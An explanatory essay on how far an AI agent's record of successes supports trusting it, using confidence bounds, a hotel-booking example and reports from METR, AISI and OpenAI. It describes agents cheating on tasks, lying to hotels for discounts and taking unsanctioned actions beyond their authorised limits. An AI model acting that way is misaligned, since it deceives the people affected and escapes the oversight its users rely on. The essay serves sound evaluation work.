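A history of success is often the easiest evidence to collect, and statistics can tell us how much it proves. Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without failing, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we set this probability equal to 0.05:

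(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An agent that fails 1% of the time has only about a 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. A clean record over 300 trials is therefore good evidence that an agent's failure rate is below about 1%. It is not good evidence that the rate is close to zero, because an agent that fails once in 200 tasks would still have a 22% chance of producing the same record.

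| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The manager's ten good bookings prove very little by this standard. By the earlier estimates of gains and losses, the agent was worth using if it failed less than about 17% of the time, and worth leaving unchecked if it failed less than 5% of the time. To be this confident that its failure rate is below those limits, she would need 17 bookings without a failure for the first and 59 for the second. She does not need that much confidence to book a hotel, but ten successes are still not strong evidence.

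The calculation covers only the failures that someone checked for. Suppose the manager's assistant confirms that each of 300 bookings has the right dates and costs less than the price limit. If the agent got some of its discounts by telling hotels that the company was a charity, those bookings would still pass. The 1% limit therefore applies only to wrong dates and excessive prices, not to lying.

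Checks that catch only some failures give proportionally weaker evidence. If inspections catch one lie in five, 300 clean inspections put the rate of detectable lies below 1%, so the rate of all lies could be as high as 5%.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 bookings were ten bookings that a tester repeated 30 times each, and the agent always did the same thing in the same circumstances, they would count as only ten trials, and the limit would be 26% instead of 1%.

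Finally, the trials have to resemble the tasks the system is meant for. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and one of its measurements of horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software set aside for it. The software's success on Ariane 4 therefore did not show that it would work on Ariane 5.

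Durán also mentions a program that had to tell huskies from wolves. It had learned to detect snow, since the wolves in its pictures tended to have snow behind them. Tested on similar pictures, it could have built up an impressive record and still have misclassified a husky photographed in snow. An explanation that highlighted the snow would have revealed the problem from a single picture. This is probably the best argument for combining the two approaches, since an explanation can show whether a system with a good record is likely to keep succeeding when conditions change.

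The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that the frequency of errors is not enough to judge reliability, because some errors are so serious that one of them should make us stop calling an algorithm reliable. Suppose a face-recognition program has identified hundreds of suspects correctly and then places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error hardly matters statistically, since one failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from about 1% to about 1.6%. But it may matter more to the innocent person than all the correct results put together.

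Durán defends reliabilism by tracing such errors to inadequate, incorrect or missing evidence of reliability. He proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their judgement that the algorithm is reliable. This approach is sensible after an error, since it leads investigators to look for the gap in the evidence. People deciding whether to use a system before anything has gone wrong also need to consider how bad an error could be.

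The sums of gain and loss can take this into account. Suppose a good booking still saves the manager 120 euros, but her agent also has access to the company's main account, and the only failure she fears would cost 100,000 euros. The agent is then worth using only if that failure happens less than about 0.12% of the time. To establish this at 95% confidence, she would need around 2,500 clean trials instead of 17. She could avoid needing so many trials by going back to the card with the 3,000-euro limit.

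### When success hides the means

In June 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it did not. METR did not regard the figures as robust, so neither deserves much weight. But a difference of more than twentyfold is hard to dismiss, and it comes entirely from a decision about which means are acceptable.

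A user who looks only at finished work is in effect making the more generous decision, because she counts a task as a success if the result seems right. The broker's client would have done the same if he had looked only at his returns. The stricter decision requires someone to examine how the model produced the result.

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%), with 19 such actions in total. If the runs were independent, the true share of runs with unsanctioned actions under the same conditions would probably be between 4% and 15%. The manager can't infer from this how often her own agent would do something similar when booking hotels, because the tasks and the model may be quite different.

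It does show how easily a short trial could mislead her. If her agent took an unsanctioned action in 8% of its bookings and she inspected every step of the first ten, she would still have a 43% chance of finding nothing wrong. If she inspected only the hotels the agent chose, she might never discover the unsanctioned actions.

The next month, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. In Manzini and colleagues' terms, this was bad news about the model's alignment but fairly good news about the developer, which had looked for the problem and delayed the product because of it. The judgement about the developer is less secure, because a company may have several reasons for delaying a release, and outsiders would need access to the tests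 to know how serious the problem was.

The later release of GPT-6.2 Astra is, on its own, weak evidence that the problem had gone away. Someone deciding whether to trust the new model with a company's accounts would want to see its results on the tests that had held back its predecessor, preferably reported by an outside evaluator.

The manager also needs less evidence if she trusts her agent with less. She might let it compare hotels and make bookings that she can cancel, but require it to ask before it sends a message in the company's name. It would still have to weigh price against travel time, but its mistakes would do little harm. She could read the log of its first few dozen bookings and give it more authority if she found nothing objectionable. But she would learn little from a good record with hotels about how it would treat the company's suppliers, so she would need new evidence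 before letting it negotiate with them.
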